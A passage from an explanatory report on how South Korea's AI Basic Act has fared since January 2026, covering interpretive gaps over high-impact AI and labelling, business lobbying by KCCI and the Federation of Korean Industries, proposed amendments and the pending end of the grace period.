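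Korea's human rights commission warned that the decree's lack of clarity would probably leave gaps and loopholes. Companies disliked the same vagueness because they feared that the rules might cover them unexpectedly. More precise criteria could partly satisfy both complaints, but the two sides would still disagree about which uses to include. In the summer of 2026, Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and ten other lawmakers proposed settling one such question in the Act itself. Their bill would classify AI as high-impact if it significantly affects decisions on workers' job placement, task allocation or personnel management, as 안 (2026) reports in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*.

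## Did the problems continue after the Act took effect?

The uncertainty that business groups had warned about continued after January 2026. Companies kept asking how to label AI output and whether their products were high-impact, and in November a lawyer was still pointing out gaps in the basic definitions. It is much harder to tell whether the Act has also been costly, as those groups feared, because MSIT has generally refrained from using its powers during the grace period and there is no known measurement of compliance costs.

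### What companies asked the support desk

MSIT's support desk had received 461 online consultations by late September 2026, according to 전자신문's *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (2026). Of these, 212 (46%) were about the transparency duty and 117 (25%) about whether a product was high-impact.

Before the Act took effect, business groups complained at least as much about high-impact AI as about labels. After it took effect, labels drew nearly twice as many questions as high-impact AI, which is unsurprising because the transparency duty covers far more products.

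The total averages about 13 consultations a week. Demand was heaviest at the start, and ZDNet Korea reported on 31 March that weekly consultations had dropped to a third. Companies may have got the answers they needed, or they may have stopped worrying once it was clear that MSIT would not fine them for a while. The figures are good evidence of which rules confused people, but they are weak evidence of how much harm the confusion did because they don't show how many companies asked or how many questions were routine.

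One complaint was that invisible watermarks are impractical because MSIT also requires a visible or audible notice. An unnamed legal expert told 전자신문 that the labelling duty should fall on AI model developers rather than on companies that offer services using their models, because developers can build in a watermark.

안 reports that two bills from July 2026 deal with labelling. Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party proposed that developers apply machine-readable marks and that service companies apply labels people can recognise. This would clarify the division of work, but it might not save start-ups much, since they can already use a visible label instead of a watermark. Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party and 16 other lawmakers proposed exempting simple editing help, such as colour correction or generating a background. Their bill is close to BSA's earlier request about minor modifications.

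### What remained unclear about high-impact AI

Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at BKL, set out the main open questions at a seminar in Seoul on 16 November 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026).

Kang's main example was a lender that builds its own AI to screen loan applications. The Act regulates companies that "provide" AI or products and services using it. The lender could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and that the AI never leaves the company. On that reading, it would be neither kind of AI business operator and would not have to tell applicants that AI had assessed them. Applicants who do not know this would find it hard to challenge the result. Kang said the rules should be clear enough to rule this argument out, but did not say it was correct.

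This gap may be wider than the one Park identified for hospitals and employers that buy AI, because their vendors at least have duties. A lender that builds its own tool has no vendor, so if the lender is not an operator, the Act doesn't require anyone to manage the risk.

Kang also asked whether the lending category extends to setting insurance premiums or to automated investing, and how to treat personnel decisions other than hiring. Lee Keun-woo had already raised some of these questions. Kang did not want all such services to count as high-impact, but asked for the law to specify the tasks it covers so that companies can predict whether a service counts.

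Kang also wanted clearer criteria for cases where an employee makes the final decision after seeing an AI score. The vendor of the ranking tool therefore had the same difficulty in November as in January.

Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told 전자신문 that people could reasonably disagree about what counts as a "serious" effect. Seon wanted the test for seriousness written into the Act or another binding legal rule, not in a ministerial notice, because it determines who has duties. A binding test would probably help companies more than another non-binding guideline.

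AI agents, a newer technology that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, raised other problems. Jung Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service told the same seminar that the Act does too little to establish who is responsible when an agent causes damage. An agent may take many steps in a short time, so investigators need records that let them reconstruct what went wrong. A model that worked properly when the developer supplied it may also develop a fault after an update. To prevent damage, a person has to approve risky steps before the agent takes them, but requiring approval at every step would defeat the purpose of using an agent.

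Jung also thought the Act did not adequately address compensation for victims. But Jung opposed adding rules merely because a problem seemed likely, and wanted the social and economic effects assessed before any new legislation.

### Fines, investigations and costs

No fines or investigations under the Act are known as of early December 2026, though MSIT could investigate a company without announcing it.

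The industry feared that a single investigation could cripple a start-up, but no such case is known. Because of the grace period, this is weak evidence that the fear was exaggerated, and it gives little indication of whether companies are complying.

No business group or government body is known to have published a measured compliance cost since January. Companies cannot easily estimate the cost, partly because some of the rules are unfinished and their details may still change. MSIT published a draft notice on high-impact operators' duties in March and one on the safety of high-performance AI in July, but had not issued a final version of either by 29 October, according to 부산일보's *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026).

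Some of the work companies do may also go beyond what the Act requires. Kang said companies were considering a "medium-risk" group for services that are not high-impact but could still harm consumers. They might want such a group even without the Act, to avoid lawsuits or bad publicity. A useful estimate of the Act's cost would have to exclude that spending.

### What KCCI said in 2026

From July to October 2026, KCCI spoke repeatedly about regulation but made no known demands about the AI Basic Act.

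At the meeting on 1 July with Cho Jeong-sik, the Speaker of the National Assembly, Chey Tae-won said that companies find "no" easier to deal with than not knowing when something will be possible. He also said that laws had to be in place in time for companies to adopt new technology, invest and train people. AI policy was on the agenda, but inews24 reports no mention of the Act, and Chey's remarks could also apply to laws unrelated to AI.

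On 28 August, Chey proposed two or three trial zones at a meeting between business associations and Prime Minister Han Seong-sook. According to inews24's *떡은 되고 빵은 안 된다* (2026), the government would first relax rules in some regions or industries and record the benefits and side effects. AI would then analyse the data to predict what wider deregulation would do, but the proposal did not concern the regulation of AI itself. Chey's examples were an industrial complex that allowed companies to make rice cakes but restricted bread, and a company that could not invest in equipment for 40 years because a local government owned land on the site.

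The government could in principle test the AI Basic Act with a trial of that kind, for instance by comparing lenders that tell applicants about AI screening with lenders that do not. Chey is not known to have suggested anything like this.

The National Assembly and business leaders launched a joint committee on the economy on 9 September, co-chaired by Cho and Chey. Chey asked lawmakers to reduce uncertainty at home, because companies could not control events abroad, and to make legislation keep pace with innovation. inews24's *국내 변수 줄여달라* (2026) reports that KCCI planned to send the committee policy proposals on AI and other advanced industries. Those proposals could yet cover the Act. The business requests from that day reported in *국회로 간 재계* (박, 2026) were for exemptions from the 52-hour working week and looser rules on compulsory closing days for large supermarkets.

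Chey said at the committee's launch that laws should change continually, as technology does. That would make it hard to keep them predictable. A company designing an AI product for 2027 would benefit if a bad rule were corrected quickly, but it would also have to follow a definition that kept changing.

KCCI's written proposals that autumn were more specific, but the known ones are about other subjects. On 15 October it sent the government 75 requests from regional companies, including changes to the fees offshore wind farms pay for using public waters and to the rules on appointing safety managers, according to *대한상의, 지역기업 규제 개선 과제 75건 건의* (김, 2026). A week later it submitted 129 more requests to a joint public-private body on regulation, which *공항 구급대 6분만에 와도 이송은 30분?* (이데일리, 2026) and *6개월마다 바뀌는 라벨 규정* (임, 2026) covered.

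The examples that 임 describes are:

- labels on food and drink, where alcohol producers may have to follow rules from as many as nine ministries
- safety harnesses, which workers cannot use with another manufacturer's fall-arrest block
- airport ambulance crews, who have to hand patients over to an outside crew instead of driving them to hospital

None of these concerns AI, though the full list of 129 may contain something that does.

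KCCI's complaint about drink labels resembles the technology industry's complaint about the AI guidelines. Alcohol labelling rules have changed more than ten times since 2020, and some changes took effect after only six months, despite a government principle of allowing at least a year. MSIT issued its final AI guidelines in the month the Act took effect. KCCI could have made the same argument about lead times against MSIT, but there is no sign that it did.

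### The Federation of Korean Industries' proposals

The Federation of Korean Industries, by contrast, sent MSIT 19 proposals specifically about the Act, based on its members' opinions. It announced them on 29 October 2026, a week after KCCI announced its 129.

The federation's leading proposal was about AI that a company develops for its own staff and shares with affiliates, not about staff using an outside chatbot. Each affiliate is a separate legal person, so a holding company that lets its subsidiaries use an internal system may be providing AI to others. The federation asked MSIT to treat such sharing as internal work if the companies meet security and management requirements.

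The federation limited its request to AI that is not high-impact, so it was not asking MSIT to exempt Kang's lender if the loan-screening system counts as high-impact. But the proposal would make the high-impact test even more important, because the test would also decide whether any duties applied to an internal system. Companies would need clear criteria before they could rely on the exemption.

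부산일보 reports that the federation also wanted duties to depend on each company's role, so that a company that turns a general office AI into a high-impact service would manage the resulting risk. The federation objected to publishing high-impact safeguards on a website, since much of the material is core technical information. It proposed requiring developers to give the information to the companies that build services on their AI. At present, developers only have to make an effort to do so. The change would help a small company that depends on a large developer, but people affected by the system would lose a source of public information.

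The federation also wanted a narrower definition of generative AI. The Act defines it as AI that produces output by imitating the structure and characteristics of its input data. The federation feared that this definition could include systems that predict a probability or recommend a product, which would then need advance notices and labels. It proposed limiting the term to AI intended to create content such as text, pictures or video. It also asked MSIT to state, for drug companies, that research tools are not high-impact, such as tools that predict toxicity before clinical trials.

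Business groups disagreed on timing. The federation urged MSIT to finish the two outstanding notices quickly, while BSA had asked in August for the safety notice to wait until the wider revision was complete. Finishing the safety notice early would let companies know what to prepare months sooner, but they might have to prepare again if the Act changed.

The proposals are better evidence about the Act than anything KCCI is known to have published, because they identify specific provisions and explain how these could cause problems. They are still a lobby group's account of its members' concerns, and 부산일보 reports no figures on how many companies share AI with affiliates or what any of the duties cost.

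### How far revision has got

The first amendments took effect on 21 July 2026, along with a revised decree. They require public bodies to consider AI products and services first and provide support for groups that have difficulty using AI, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026). They also created a procedure for confirming that something is an AI product for public procurement. Lee Kwang-wook distinguishes this procedure from MSIT's confirmation of high-impact status. The changes may help companies sell AI to the government, but they did not settle the high-impact criteria, which the industry was still complaining about on the day the amendments took effect.

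Lawmakers proposed nine further amendments between 22 June and 3 August. These included the two labelling bills and one that would confirm that developers can use non-personal data for training. Others would add duties rather than lighten the rules. Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and 11 other lawmakers wanted operators to set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine others wanted the state to designate and manage models that pose serious risks to national security or public safety. By 7 August, seven of the nine bills had gone to the responsible committee.

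MSIT has been preparing its own changes. In late March it set up a 50-member study group with divisions for legal scholars, industry and civil society. A smaller group began turning the discussions into draft clauses in September, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수* (2026). The National Information Society Agency, which runs the drafting work, was considering writing two or more versions of a clause where members strongly disagreed. This would record the disagreement openly without settling it. MSIT planned to pursue the changes in the last quarter of 2026, but no final text is known so far.

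On 6 November, the National AI Strategy Committee adopted principles for all AI legislation. It told ministries to amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones, and to clarify the standards companies already face before adding duties. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선* (김, 2026) notes exceptions for defence and national security, which the Act does not cover, and possibly for fields such as data centres. The committee also allowed for rapid legislation if the misuse of AI endangers life, safety or basic rights and existing laws cannot deal with it.

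The committee was responding to a surge in bills mentioning AI. Members of the current Assembly had proposed 477 in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. Ha Jung-woo, the committee's vice-chair, said the aim was to make the rules predictable for companies and to make the public feel safe, according to 전자신문's *AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화* (2026).

The principles are close to what companies had asked for, but they do not specify whether insurance pricing is high-impact or whether a lender's internal AI is covered. They guide ministries, but lawmakers can still propose new duties.

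There is no known decision to extend the grace period beyond January 2027. On 29 October, 부산일보 still described it as lasting at least a year. If MSIT ends it on the earliest possible date, 22 January, Kang's lender could face an investigation before anyone has settled whether it is an AI business operator.
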